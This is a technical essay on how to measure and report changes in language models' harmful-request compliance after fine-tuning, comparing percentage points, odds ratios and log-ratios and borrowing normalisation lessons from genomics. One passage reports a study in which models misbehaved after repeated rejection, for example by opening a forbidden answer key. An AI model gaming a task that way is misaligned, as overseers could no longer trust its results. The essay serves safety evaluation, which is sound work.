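Ministral-8B changed more than twice as much as Qwen3-14B in points, but less than half as much in log-odds. The points matter more to someone deciding whether to release the models, because the Ministral fine-tune gives 219 extra harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests, against 97 for the Qwen one, and now complies with nearly half of such requests. For someone asking how strongly the training affected each model's tendency to refuse, "kept refusal" is an odd label for Qwen3-14B, whose compliance rose eightfold. One more compliant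 answer would have changed that label.

A threshold set at a fixed number of percentage points also requires a larger change in odds from some models than from others. Llama-3.1-8B, which starts at 0.7%, must multiply its odds of compliance by about 17 to cross the threshold, while Ministral-8B must multiply its odds by only 1.6.

Cao and colleagues' conclusions don't depend on the threshold, which they use only to name two groups. They mainly asked whether models that comply more often have stopped recognising harmful requests. They fitted a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in every model. At the last token before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless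 requests shrank, and it shrank more where compliance had risen more. The rank correlation between the rise in compliance and the remaining gap was −0.87 across all 138 models, and calculating it doesn't require a threshold.

They also repeated the comparison with lines at 5 and 15 points. At 5 points, 74 LoRA fine-tunes count as having weakened refusal, including the Qwen3-14B case, compared with 66 at 10 points and 53 at 15. In most of the models, every fine-tune above the line still had a smaller gap than every fine-tune below it.

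The probe also gives a reason to doubt the "kept refusal" label for that case. The gap had shrunk to 0.54 of its original size, close to the 0.35 to 0.49 of the Qwen3-14B fine-tunes that did cross the threshold. The maths and medical fine-tunes of the same model kept more of the gap. Training seems to have had a partial effect here, which a yes-or-no label can't record.

The choice of scale doesn't affect rank correlations within a single model. All fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B start from the same rate, so their changes rank in the same order whether measured in points, ratios or log-odds. Across models, the order can depend on the scale, as the two cases show, so the figure of −0.87 might have been different if Cao and colleagues had ranked the changes by log-odds.

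### Misreadings and small counts

Readers easily mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates. The two are close when both rates are low, but according to *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021*, they begin to differ appreciably once the rates move apart and at least one passes 10%. For Qwen3-14B, the odds ratio is 8.9 and the ratio of rates is 8.0, which is a tolerable difference. But when Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly, one run went from 2 compliant answers to 243, or from 0.7% to 84.4%. The odds ratio is 772, while the ratio of rates is about 122, so reading the odds ratio as 772 times as many harmful answers overstates the increase by a factor of more than six. Even if the model had complied with every request, the ratio of rates could not have exceeded 144.

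Log-odds also magnify small changes near zero. After one of the GSM8K runs, Qwen3-32B went from 6 compliant answers to 1. Its rate fell by 1.7 percentage points, but its log-odds fell by 1.81, almost twice the log-odds change in Ministral-8B, where 63 more answers became harmful. A few disputed labels could account for much of Qwen3-32B's fall. The two judges disagreed on about 1.3% of the LoRA answers from the seven main models, or roughly four answers per model if the disagreements were spread evenly. If the last compliant answer had also disappeared, the log-odds would have been minus infinity, so zero counts need separate treatment.

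Sometimes this magnification is useful. If a model's harmful compliance rises from 0.1% to 1%, the difference is only 0.9 points, which looks negligible. The log-odds rise by 2.31, which gives a better idea of how much the model changed. A service that receives a million harmful requests would give 9,000 more harmful answers. Measuring rates this low requires more than 288 prompts.

### Why odds ratios do not average

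A less obvious objection concerns prompt sets that mix different kinds of request. Suppose half the prompts in a set are blatantly harmful and half are borderline. The baseline model complies with 10% of the blatant requests and 90% of the borderline ones, and fine-tuning multiplies the odds of compliance by exactly four in each group:

| | Before | After | Difference | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
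|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant requests | 10.0% | 30.8% | +20.8 points | 3.08 | 4.00 |
| Borderline requests | 90.0% | 97.3% | +7.3 points | 1.08 | 4.00 |
| All requests | 50.0% | 64.0% | +14.0 points | 1.28 | 1.78 |

The group differences in points average to the pooled difference. The pooled ratio of rates is also an average of the group ratios, weighted by each group's share of the compliant answers at the start. But the pooled odds ratio is 1.78, even though every group has an odds ratio of 4.

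A model that starts at 50% must reach 80%, a rise of 30 points, to quadruple its odds. No group of requests here starts at 50%. The blatant requests start so low that quadrupling the odds adds only 20.8 points, and the borderline requests start so high that they have almost no room to rise. When the two groups are pooled, the rate starts at 50% and rises by 14 points, which is much less than a fourfold increase in odds.

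Statisticians call this property *non-collapsibility*. Campbell and Jansen (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, explain that a measure is non-collapsible when its value in a mixed population is not a weighted average of its values in the subgroups, even if the treatment works equally well in all of them. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, provide weights that make the risk difference and the risk ratio average correctly, and prove that no such general weights exist for the odds ratio. *Making apples from oranges* stresses that the discrepancy remains even in a perfectly run randomised trial of any size.

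Two evaluators could therefore test the same fine-tuned model and report odds ratios of 4 and 1.78 because one used only blatant requests and the other used a mixture. Neither would have made a mistake, but a reader comparing the numbers would think the results conflicted.

Medical researchers are fairly relaxed about how much this matters in practice. Campbell and Jansen work through an invented trial of a treatment for lung disease. Half the patients are smokers with a risk of 50%, half are non-smokers with a risk of 12%, and the treatment changes the log-odds by −0.5 in both groups. The pooled change is −0.425, which is 15% smaller than the change in each group. Campbell and Jansen suspect that the distortion is usually small compared with sampling error. Whitcomb and Naimi (2021) similarly object that the standard examples of non-collapsibility rely on unlikely, extreme relationships.

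Evaluators have more reason to worry than medical researchers do. Campbell and Jansen advise caution when the starting log-odds of different studies span more than one or two units, and the blatant and borderline requests above are 4.4 units apart. Such a gap is not unusual, because many prompt sets deliberately combine requests that a model nearly always refuses with requests that it nearly always answers. Few medical trials include both patients who are almost sure to fall ill and patients who are almost sure to stay well.

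The odds ratio can also be defended. Geneticists who search for DNA variants linked to disease meet the same problem, because a variant acts against many different genetic backgrounds. *Underestimated Effect Sizes in GWAS* repeats the point that non-collapsibility is technically not a bias, because the effect within a group and the effect in the whole population are different quantities, and the researcher has to decide which to estimate. An evaluator who wants to know how training affects a given kind of request should use the odds ratio for that kind of request.

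*The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) proposes combining groups by the geometric mean of their odds, which preserves a constant odds ratio. For two equal groups, this mean is the square root of the product of their odds. In the example, the odds before fine-tuning are 1/9 and 9, with a geometric mean of 1. Afterwards they are 4/9 and 36, with a geometric mean of 4. The ratio is therefore 4, the same as in each group. This method is equivalent to averaging the groups' changes in log-odds, so it recovers the change they share, but the result no longer tracks the total number of harmful answers. It also fails if any group has a rate of exactly 0% or 100%.

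If fine-tuning leaves the rate in every group unchanged and both tests use the same mix of prompts, the pooled odds ratio is 1, so non-collapsibility cannot create the appearance of a change where there is none. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) makes the general version of this point and argues that real differences between groups are a much more serious threat. Suppose a fine-tune quadruples the odds of compliance for hacking requests and changes nothing else. A pooled figure on any of the four scales would hide this, although it is what a safety team most needs to know. Reporting results separately for each kind of prompt deals with both non-collapsibility and differences between groups.

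### Do log-odds make different models comparable?

An idealised example shows why log-odds might suit this purpose. Suppose each harmful request has a score for how strongly it pulls the model towards complying, the model complies whenever the score is above zero, and fine-tuning adds the same amount to every score. The number of answers that flip depends on how many requests scored just below zero, so the same shift can produce a large or a small change in points. If the scores follow a logistic distribution, which is a type of bell-shaped curve, with the same spread in every model, the shift raises the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting rate, so the change in log-odds measures the shift itself. If the scores are more tightly bunched in some models than in others, the change in log-odds also depends on that spread.

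Medical statisticians have argued for years about a similar assumption. Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, want odds ratios to replace risk ratios in clinical trials. When they hold the odds ratio constant, the risk ratio drifts towards 1 as the outcome becomes more common, so they conclude that only the odds ratio measures the effect alone. They recommend converting it back into a rate for whatever starting rate applies:

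p<sub>1</sub> = OR × p<sub>0</sub> / (1 + p<sub>0</sub> × (OR − 1)).

If the Qwen3-14B odds ratio of 8.9 carried over to a model that starts at 24.3%, that model would end at 74%. The Ministral-8B odds ratio of 2.7 would take a model from 1.4% to only 3.6%.

Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, call this reasoning circular because it assumes a constant odds ratio and then finds that the odds ratio is constant. They examined 20,198 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier trials) and found that neither measure is universally portable, since how well each carries over varies by setting. They recommend reporting how effects vary with the starting risk. Their position seems stronger, because it takes data rather than algebra to establish whether a treatment changes the odds equally in different populations.

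The results from Cao and colleagues allow a small test for language models. All eight models received the same Dolly training, so if log-odds removed the influence of the starting rate, the changes should be similar, or at least unrelated to it. The table uses the middle result of each model's three LoRA runs:

| Model | Before | After | Difference in points | Odds ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
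| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 44.1% | +43.4 | 113 | +4.73 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 17.0% | +16.3 | 29 | +3.38 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 37.8% | +36.8 | 58 | +4.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 18.1% | +16.7 | 16 | +2.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 18.8% | +16.7 | 11 | +2.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 27.8% | +24.7 | 12 | +2.48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 14.6% | +7.3 | 2.2 | +0.78 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 50.7% | +26.4 | 3.2 | +1.16 |

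The change in log-odds varied with the starting rate. Models that began near zero moved by roughly 2.4 to 4.7, and the two that began highest moved by about 1. The rises also varied when measured in points, ranging from 7 to 43 points.

Some of this pattern is probably an artefact, because the starting rate is used to calculate the change. A baseline count that is low by chance therefore makes the change look larger. Three of the Qwen models gained almost the same number of compliant answers (47, 48 and 48), but their log-odds changes differ by up to 1.0, mainly because they started with 2, 4 and 6. The eight models also differ in size, developer and earlier safety training, so comparing them can't explain the rest of the pattern. Even so, the results show that evaluators can't assume log-odds changes are comparable across models. If one model's log-odds rise by 2.7 and another's by 1.2,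 fine-tuning may have pushed the first model harder, or that model may simply have started from a lower rate.

### Choosing what to report

Medical journals have a workable convention for reporting effects on outcomes that either happen or don't. Under CONSORT (2025), a checklist for reports of randomised trials, researchers should report both an absolute and a relative measure of the effect. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of an earlier version of the checklist, explains that relative measures are generally more stable across starting risks, but that on their own they can make an effect on a rare outcome seem more important than it is. Reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8% to 20% of trials reported both.

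Safety claims are especially prone to this problem because developers like to announce harm reductions as percentages. One GSM8K run took Qwen3-32B from 6 compliant answers to 1, cutting harmful compliance by 83%. Another took Ministral-8B from 70 to 63, a cut of 10%. The Qwen3-32B change prevents 17 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests, and the Ministral-8B change prevents 24, though either could be due to chance. Reporting only the percentages would make the less useful change look eight times better.

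*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports one result in points and another in log-odds. The researchers rejected a model's answers seven times in a row and then gave it chances to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. Fine-tuning the model on its own worked solutions, together with exercises in correcting mistakes, reduced misbehaviour from 64.7% to 48.4%, which they report as a fall of 16.3 points. They also tested whether internal signs of frustration predict misbehaviour, and found that each standard deviation increase in the frustration signal was associated with a rise of 0.27 in the log-odds, an odds ratio of 1.31. No single figure in points would describe this second result, because the same odds ratio would add about 6 points to a misbehaviour rate of 65% but only about 1.5 points to a rate of 5%.

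For harm, an evaluator should report the raw rates before and after fine-tuning, with their counts, and the difference in points. The change in log-odds is better for comparing changes between models or behaviours that started at different rates, provided that the evaluator also gives the starting rates and reports very different kinds of prompt separately. An evaluator should never report a relative reduction alone. In the Qwen3-14B run, for example, harmful compliance rose from 4 to 32 of 288 requests (1.4% to 11.1%), an increase of 9.7 points and 2.18 in log-odds.

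## Comparing behaviours without an outside reference

The log-odds of a behaviour compare it with everything else the model did. When the judge uses only two labels, the change in log-odds fully describes the change in behaviour rates. With four or five labels, "everything else" can include behaviours that moved in opposite directions, and an evaluator may want to know how one changed relative to another. Methods for such comparisons go back to 1897, when the statistician Karl Pearson warned biologists about dividing several measurements by the same quantity.

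Suppose a researcher records three unrelated numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, for each of many animals, then calculates *x*/*z* and *y*/*z*. The ratios will tend to rise and fall together, because a large *z* lowers both. In a simulation of 500 cases where the three numbers were independent and each typically varied by 10% around its average, the ratios had a correlation of 0.53. Shares of a total have the same problem, since they all have the same divisor.

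John Aitchison's remedy, in a paper he read to the Royal Statistical Society in 1982, was to analyse the logarithms of the ratios between parts, which do not depend on the total. Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues (2022) point out in *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* that his four data sets had only three to ten parts each. An outcome table is about that size, whereas a modern sequencing study can have thousands of parts.

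If the shares are x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>D</sub>, the three basic forms are:

- pairwise log-ratio = ln(x<sub>j</sub> / x<sub>k</sub>), for any two categories
- additive log-ratio = ln(x<sub>j</sub> / x<sub>ref</sub>), with the same reference category for every *j*
- centred log-ratio = ln(x<sub>j</sub> / g), where g = (x<sub>1</sub> · x<sub>2</sub> · … · x<sub>D</sub>)<sup>1/D</sup> is the geometric mean of all the shares

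Four categories have six pairwise log-ratios, but any three that share a reference determine the other three by subtraction. The centred log-ratio of a category is the average of its log-ratios against every category, including itself. With two categories, the pairwise log-ratio is the log-odds.

Ratios also stay the same when a researcher leaves some categories out. Greenacre and colleagues illustrate this with 6,799 soil samples from Northern Ireland. The correlation between the shares of lanthanum and yttrium was 0.479 when the shares were calculated from all 52 measured elements, but −0.344 when they were calculated from the nine rare earth elements alone. The ratio of lanthanum to yttrium in each sample is the same either way, because dropping the other elements divides both shares by the same number.

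Deleting incoherent answers changes the shares of refusal and compliance but not the ratio between them. It can change their centred log-ratios, because the deleted category was part of the geometric mean.

### Four hundred harmful requests

In an invented example, a model answers 400 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The last four columns give the change in each category as a natural logarithm, first for its plain share and then against three different references:

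| Answer | Before | After | As a share | Against refusal | Against compliance | Against the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 340 | 272 | −0.22 | 0 | −1.54 | −0.95 |
| Deflection | 40 | 48 | +0.18 | +0.41 | −1.14 | −0.54 |
| Compliance | 16 | 60 | +1.32 | +1.54 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Incoherence | 4 | 20 | +1.61 | +1.83 | +0.29 | +0.89 |

Deflection rises in two of these columns and falls in the other two, and all four numbers are correct. The model gave eight more deflections, so their share of all answers rose from 10% to 12%, which is +0.18 on the log scale. Among answers that refused or deflected, the share that deflected rose from 10.5% to 15.0%, which corresponds to +0.41. Among answers that deflected or complied, the share that deflected fell from 71.4% to 44.4%, which corresponds to −1.14.

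An evaluator might reasonably want either of the last two comparisons. A rise in deflection relative to refusal means that when the model does not help, it now more often steers the user elsewhere instead of refusing. A fall in deflection relative to compliance means that when the model does not refuse outright, it now more often gives the user what they asked for. But reporting the −1.14 as "deflection fell" would mislead readers who took it to mean that the number of deflections fell.

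The −0.54 is harder to put into words, because the geometric mean of the four answer shares is of no practical interest in itself. The mean also depends heavily on the rarest category. Its logarithm rose by 0.72, the average of the four changes in the share column. Incoherence contributed 0.40 of that, more than half, although it made up only 1% of the answers at the start.

If the judge had labelled two of the four incoherent baseline answers as refusals, deflection's change against the geometric mean would have been −0.71 instead of −0.54. If the judge had instead labelled four more refusals as incoherent, making eight, it would have been −0.37. Neither relabelling affects any deflection. Leaving incoherent answers out of the table altogether gives −0.24. The changes against refusal move by only about 0.01 in the two relabelling cases, and the change against compliance does not move at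 all. (With no incoherent answers at baseline, the geometric mean would be zero and the centred log-ratio undefined.)

A common category therefore makes a steadier reference than a rare one. Greenacre and colleagues note that geochemists often choose silicon, which is abundant and has a fairly stable share across samples. When the reference barely changes, a log-ratio against it behaves almost like the logarithm of the other category's share. Refusal is abundant here but not stable, since this fine-tuning changed it more than any other behaviour in absolute terms. It is still a useful reference if the report names it in the same sentence as the result.

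The arithmetic also can't show what the incoherent answers would otherwise have been, which can affect the ratio of compliance to refusal even though deleting those answers doesn't. The odds of compliance against refusal rose by a factor of 4.7, whether or not the incoherent answers are counted. But if the model would otherwise have complied with all 16 requests behind the additional incoherent answers, a fine-tune that kept its writing coherent would have produced 76 compliant answers, and the factor would have been 5.9.

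### What brushing teeth did to the shares

Morton and colleagues compared shares and ratios in an experiment where they could also count the bacteria. Nine volunteers let saliva run into a tube for five minutes before and after brushing their teeth. The researchers sequenced bacterial DNA from 32 samples and counted the cells with a flow cytometer, which detects individual cells as they pass through a beam of light. Brushing greatly reduced the total number of bacteria.

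The share of the genus *Actinomyces* rose significantly after brushing (p = 0.002), and that of *Haemophilus* fell (also p = 0.002). The researchers then estimated the number of cells in each genus by multiplying its share by the total count. The estimated number of *Haemophilus* cells had fallen, though the change was barely significant (p = 0.048), while the number of *Actinomyces* cells had not risen. The share of *Actinomyces* grew because brushing removed a larger fraction of the other bacteria. This fits where the two genera live, since *Actinomyces* clings to the surface of the tooth and *Haemophilus* is usually on the outside of the plaque.

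Across all the genera, test statistics calculated from shares had a rank correlation of only 0.53 with those calculated from cell numbers, and the correlation for p-values was 0.09. When Morton and colleagues instead tested the ratio of each genus to *Actinomyces*, shares and cell numbers gave identical results.

That perfect agreement is a matter of algebra. If *N* is the total number of cells, the estimated number in genus *i* is N · p<sub>i</sub>, so

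(N · p<sub>i</sub>) / (N · p<sub>ref</sub>) = p<sub>i</sub> / p<sub>ref</sub>.

The total cancels in every sample, so the result would have been the same even with a badly miscalibrated cytometer. The informative finding is how often the shares were misleading, which depended on brushing's actual effect on the total.

*Actinomyces* also rose relative to *Haemophilus* (p < 0.0001), but as with bacteria A and B, only the cell counts could show which of the two had changed.

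### Ranking by relative change

With hundreds of species, there are too many possible pairs to test them all. Morton and colleagues therefore rank species by how much their shares changed on the log scale. The ranking works because an unknown total affects every species in the same way:

change in log amount = change in log share + change in log total.

The last term is the same for every species, so adding it doesn't change their order. The species with the largest rise in share therefore also has the largest change in amount, where a small fall counts as larger than a big one.

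In the saliva samples, *Actinomyces* was among the highest-ranked bacteria because it had lost less than the others, although brushing had depleted the bacteria in general. A species in the middle of the ranking, with a relative change near zero, may also have changed in absolute abundance.

In the 400-request example, the order is incoherence, compliance, deflection, refusal, whichever reference the evaluator chooses. An evaluator therefore doesn't need a reference to find out which kind of answer grew fastest. The counts are still needed to show that the first three categories rose and refusal fell.

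Ranking behaviours measured on separate prompt sets is less reliable. Sycophancy on one set and hallucination on another do not share a total, so no single constant cancels, and the order can depend on whether the evaluator uses points or log-odds, as it did for Qwen3-14B and Ministral-8B.

### Subtracting the median change

Many genomics programs try to recover the missing constant from the data. Biologists use one of them, DESeq2, to find genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. For each sample, DESeq2 divides each gene's count by that gene's typical count across all the samples, takes the median of these quotients, and divides every count by that median. If most genes are equally active in every sample, the median reflects only how many reads the machine produced for that sample, so dividing by it removes differences in read numbers between samples.

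An evaluator could measure many behaviours, calculate the change in log-odds for each and subtract the median change. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-odds of sycophancy by 1.5 and changes those of seven other behaviours by between −0.1 and +0.1, with a median change of zero across all eight. Subtracting the median leaves the change in sycophancy at 1.5. If a stricter judge had also lowered every log-odds by 0.3, the median change would be −0.3, and subtracting it would still give 1.5 for sycophancy.

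Suppose that fine-tuning makes all eight behaviours more common, with changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0. The median is 1.2, and subtracting it gives −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, +0.1, +0.2, +0.4 and +0.8. Half of the behaviours seem to have improved, although every one got worse. The adjusted numbers still show which behaviours rose more than the typical one, but a reader who takes zero to mean "no change" will underestimate each increase by 1.2.

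Broad fine-tuning effects of this kind are too common for the median to be the default reference. Domingues and colleagues found them in six of their eight models. In the worst affected model, subtracting the median would have made the smallest increase, which was in help with weapons of mass destruction, look like a decrease.

Biologists have seen the same failure when studying cells with high levels of c-Myc, a protein that drives many cancers. Quinn and colleagues report that these cells make more of about 90% of their RNA transcripts (the working copies of genes), with no matching fall in the rest. A program that treats the typical gene as unchanged will hide most of the increase, and its output may show the few stable genes as having become less active.

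Roche and Mukherjee (2022), in *The accuracy of absolute differential abundance analysis from relative count data*, measured how often such assumptions cause errors. They simulated 5,625 data sets with known true amounts, removed the information about totals, and checked whether five programs that rescale the counts still found the right changes. The programs generally did well, with a median *sensitivity* (the share of real changes found) of 0.91 and a median *specificity* (the share of unchanged items correctly left alone) of 0.89. In edgeR, a widely used program, switching off the rescaling and relying on the plain read total cut the median specificity from 0.88 to 0.35.

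The failures occurred mostly when many items had changed. In simulations of bacterial communities, the programs wrongly flagged over half of the unchanged species in more than 14% of cases (specificity below 0.5). Rescaling is therefore much better than ignoring the problem when most items stay the same, but unreliable otherwise.

Using the most common change as the reference, instead of the median, may work better. In *Sparse Bayesian Partially Identified Models for Sequence Count Data*, Gu, Chiaromonte and Silverman (2025) find the peak in the distribution of changes and treat the items near it as unchanged. This approach can still work when more than half of the items change, if their changes are scattered and the unchanged items form a clear cluster. In their simulations, the share of false findings stayed below 5% even when 65% of the species had changed.

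The method performed less well on a real data set where most bacteria had changed, because the peak lay among the changed ones. Eight behaviours are far too few to show where the peak is. The method might suit an evaluation that scored several hundred behaviours separately, if the evaluator had reason to think that a cluster of them had stayed the same.

### Treating the total as uncertain

All of these adjustments replace an unknown number with a single guess. *Scale Reliant Inference* (Nixon, Letourneau and colleagues, 2022) argues that the guess should come with a stated uncertainty. Scale reliant inference means answering a question that depends on the total (the *scale*) from data that give only the shares. For example, the total is needed to tell whether a species became more common, but not whether it became more common relative to another species, because the total cancels in that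 comparison.

They prove that without outside information about the total, every estimate for questions of the second kind is biased and does not converge to the true value, however much sequencing is done. When the shares place no limit on the answer, no method can produce confidence intervals with guaranteed coverage either.

Their alternative works by simulation:

1. Draw a set of shares that is consistent with the observed counts.
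2. Draw a change in the total from a range that the researcher has stated.
3. Add the two on the log scale to get a change in amount for each species.
4. Repeat many times, and report a change only if nearly all the draws agree on its direction.

A conventional reference amounts to skipping the second step and using one fixed number. In the 400-request example, deflection changed by −0.54 relative to the geometric mean. Reading that as a real fall in deflections, from 40 to about 23, implicitly assumes that the total fell from 400 answers to 194. A microbiologist might be unable to rule out such a fall in the total, but the evaluator knows that the model gave 400 answers both times.

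Nixon and colleagues simulated what happens when the fixed number is wrong. In their simulated gut of 20 species, an antibiotic reduced four. They analysed the resulting counts with DESeq2 and with ALDEx2, a program that originally used the centred log-ratio. With only 20 samples, more than 60% of the changes each program reported were false. This proportion, the *false discovery rate*, rose towards 80% as they added samples and the programs came to flag all 20 species.

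More data made the results worse because a larger sample narrows the uncertainty interval around an estimate without moving the estimate closer to the truth. A small error in the assumed total goes unnoticed when the interval is wide but looks like a significant change in every species when it is narrow.

Nixon and colleagues found that giving ALDEx2 even a modest range for the total, instead of a single value, removed all the false findings and kept three of the four real ones. They then tested this approach on real bacteria in eight artificial guts, which they started with 100 ml of faecal material and kept at 400 ml for two weeks. They expected the total number of bacteria to rise about fourfold, based on the volumes alone. An analysis that used this rough estimate, with a margin of error, flagged the same species as one based on measured cell counts. ALDEx2 and DESeq2, in their usual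 forms, found only 14% and 18% of those species, respectively.

The results on the artificial guts are encouraging, but that test was easy because the researchers could estimate the total well from the volumes. The method's results on other data are more mixed. In *Not every gene is special*, Dos Santos, Murariu and colleagues (2026) took 11 real data sets, shuffled the group labels so that no real differences remained, and then added artificial changes to about 5% of the genes or species. They repeated this 100 times for each data set.

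DESeq2, edgeR and a third standard program, limma, had the highest false discovery rates in every data set. Allowing for an uncertain total lowered the rate, to below 5% at the wider settings, but at those settings ALDEx2 missed more than half of the real changes in some data sets. No program had both a low false discovery rate and high sensitivity. In an analysis of breast tumours, ALDEx2 at its widest setting also dropped *ERBB2* and *KRAS*, two well-known cancer genes, from its findings despite a twofold difference in their activity.

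The study's false discovery rate rose to about 80% when only large changes were considered. Raising the threshold for the size of the artificial changes reduced the number of true findings counted but kept all the false ones, so the rate had to rise. The increase therefore doesn't show that large differences are the least trustworthy. Comparing programs at the same threshold is more informative.

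A shorter list of findings is not necessarily a better one. In *Explicit Scale Simulation for analysis of RNA-sequencing count data with ALDEx2* (Gloor, Nixon and Silverman, 2025), DESeq2 identifies 79% of 5,891 yeast transcripts as differing between a normal strain and a mutant, and the original ALDEx2 identifies 71%. When ALDEx2 allows for a range of possible totals, it finds only 205 transcripts, about 3%. The researchers consider the larger figures biologically unrealistic. They may be right, but the experiment had no independent count of the transcripts, so the data cannot show how many of the discarded changes were real.

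The result also depends on where the researcher centres the range, because even a wide range could exclude the true value if its centre is wrong. Dos Santos and Gloor (2026), in *Incorporating Scale Uncertainty into Differential Expression Analyses Using ALDEx2*, compared gene activity in vaginal samples from healthy women and women with bacterial vaginosis. The geometric mean of all gene functions implied an eightfold difference in scale between the groups. When they used only "housekeeping" functions that every cell needs, such as building proteins, they estimated the difference at about 14%. Their code gets the first figure by subtracting logarithms and the second by dividing them, so the two are not strictly comparable.

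Developers of ALDEx2 or of scale reliant inference took part in all of these studies, so tests by other groups would be valuable. The basic argument, which doesn't depend on those tests, is that if the data contain no information about a quantity, any precision in an estimate of it must come from an assumption.

An evaluator does not need these methods for an ordinary outcome table, because the total is known. They would be useful for data from a deployed model. Suppose a company reviews a sample of 1,000 flagged conversations before an update and another 1,000 after it, and the number about weapons falls from 400 to 250 while the number about hacking rises from 600 to 750. Weapons conversations have halved relative to hacking ones, whatever the total. If the company knows only that the total number of flagged conversations did not fall and at most tripled, the change in weapons conversations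 may be anything from a 38% fall to an 88% rise. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting the fall in their share.

### Whether simpler methods do as well

Some of the strongest critics of log-ratio analysis use it themselves. Greenacre and colleagues argue that results need only stay nearly the same when a researcher drops some parts. They therefore accept simpler transformations that can handle zeros, such as raising each share to a small power. They particularly criticise *isometric* log-ratios, which preserve distances between samples but do so through elaborate comparisons of one geometric mean with another. In their geochemical and genetic examples, plain pairwise log-ratios worked well and were much easier to interpret.

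Their case for tolerating small inconsistencies is weaker for outcome tables, because dropping one of four kinds of answer can change the other shares a great deal, whereas dropping one of several thousand genes hardly changes them. Their preference for pairwise ratios carries over easily, since an evaluator can explain "compliance relative to refusal" to almost anyone.

Nixon and colleagues raise a different objection, that a method can follow every formal rule of the field and still not answer the question. In their example, an ecologist wants to know how an invasive beetle affects the number of plants of three species but can measure only each species' share of the forest. The ecologist could correctly calculate centred log-ratios and still get the wrong answer, because these describe shares relative to an average rather than numbers of plants.

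The results of comparisons between methods are also less favourable to sophisticated techniques than the theory might suggest. Pelto, Auranen and colleagues (2025), in *Elementary methods provide more replicable results in microbial differential abundance analysis*, applied 14 methods to data from 53 studies of human gut bacteria. They split 57 data sets in half at random, five times each, and checked whether significant findings in one half reappeared in the other:

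| Method | Significant findings | Replicated in the other half | Significant in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank test on plain shares | 3,105 | 76% | within the acceptable limit |
| *t*-test on the logarithms of shares | 2,923 | 77% | within the acceptable limit |
| ALDEx2 (centred log-ratio) | 1,788 | 79% | within the acceptable limit |
| DESeq2 | 5,767 | 45% | 7.2% |
| edgeR | 6,397 | 42% | 6.3% |

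Findings from the two elementary tests replicated about as well as those from ALDEx2, and there were over 60% more of them. DESeq2 and edgeR produced the most findings, but fewer than half replicated, and their rate of contradictions was far above the limit of roughly 0.1% that Pelto and colleagues had calculated for a sound method. Between separate studies, 44% of the elementary tests' findings replicated, compared with 25% for DESeq2 and 33% for edgeR.

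Replication can't reveal an error that recurs in every dataset, though. If a disease always reduces the total number of bacteria, the shares of the survivors will rise in both halves of the data and in every later study, so an analysis of plain shares would replicate perfectly while being wrong about the amounts. Pelto and colleagues acknowledge that large differences in totals can produce spurious results and that their data may not include such cases. They checked one mouse study in which researchers had measured the totals, and found that the simple methods got the direction of change right about as often as the others.

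Log-ratios have had mixed results in prediction too. Yerke, Fry Brumit and Fodor (2024), in *Proportion-based normalizations outperform compositional data transformations in machine learning applications*, found that plain shares worked better than log-ratios. But *Benchmarking and optimizing microbiome-based bioinformatics workflow for non-invasive detection of intestinal tumors* reports that centred log-ratios and other logarithmic or rank-based transformations worked better than untransformed data for detecting bowel tumours. Neither result is much evidence about how to measure change, because a program can predict disease well from a misleading share if the share is misleading in the same way every time.

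These disputes matter less to an evaluator than to a microbiologist, because the evaluator has the actual counts. A pairwise log-ratio is a useful addition to those counts when the question concerns the balance between two kinds of answer, such as whether a model that has stopped refusing now deflects or complies. The evaluator should choose the pair before seeing the results, because with four categories an author could pick a pair that shows deflection rising or one that shows it falling. The geometric mean is of little use in a table this small, and the median change is safe to use only if the evaluator has separate evidence that most behaviours did not change.

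## Anchors: known cases that show whether the measurement moved

Relative rates alone can't establish that most behaviours stayed the same. An evaluator can get outside evidence from an *anchor*, a test case or model with a known or fixed status that they measure again in every run. If the anchor's result changes, the measurement has moved. Spike-ins serve as anchors in genomics, and the best-known case in which they overturned a conclusion comes from cancer research.

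### The RNA that normalisation hid

Lin, Lovén and colleagues (2012), in *Transcriptional Amplification in Tumor Cells with Elevated c-Myc*, studied lymphoma cells in which an antibiotic kept the gene for c-Myc almost silent. Within 24 hours of washing out the antibiotic, c-Myc rose from 13,000 to 362,000 molecules per cell, and total RNA per cell rose 1.5-fold. They also estimated the number of transcripts per cell for 1,388 genes. Of the genes clearly active at the start, 96% became more active, with an average increase of 2.4-fold, while the silent genes remained silent.

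In *c-Myc is a universal amplifier of expressed genes in lymphocytes*, Nie, Hu and colleagues (2012) studied mouse immune cells. When they normalised their data in the conventional way, about two thirds of the responding genes appeared to have gone up and one third down. That pattern suggests a protein that switches some genes on and others off. They concluded only after further analysis that c-Myc raises the output of nearly all active genes.

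The distortion starts before sequencing, because laboratories usually take the same weight of RNA from each sample. *The Influence of the Global Gene Expression Shift on Downstream Analyses* (Xu and Zhang, 2016) explains the effect with an invented example. If test cells hold twice as much RNA as control cells, the laboratory unknowingly compares 1,000 test cells with 2,000 control cells. A gene that doubled its output per cell then seems unchanged, and an unchanged gene seems to have halved its output.

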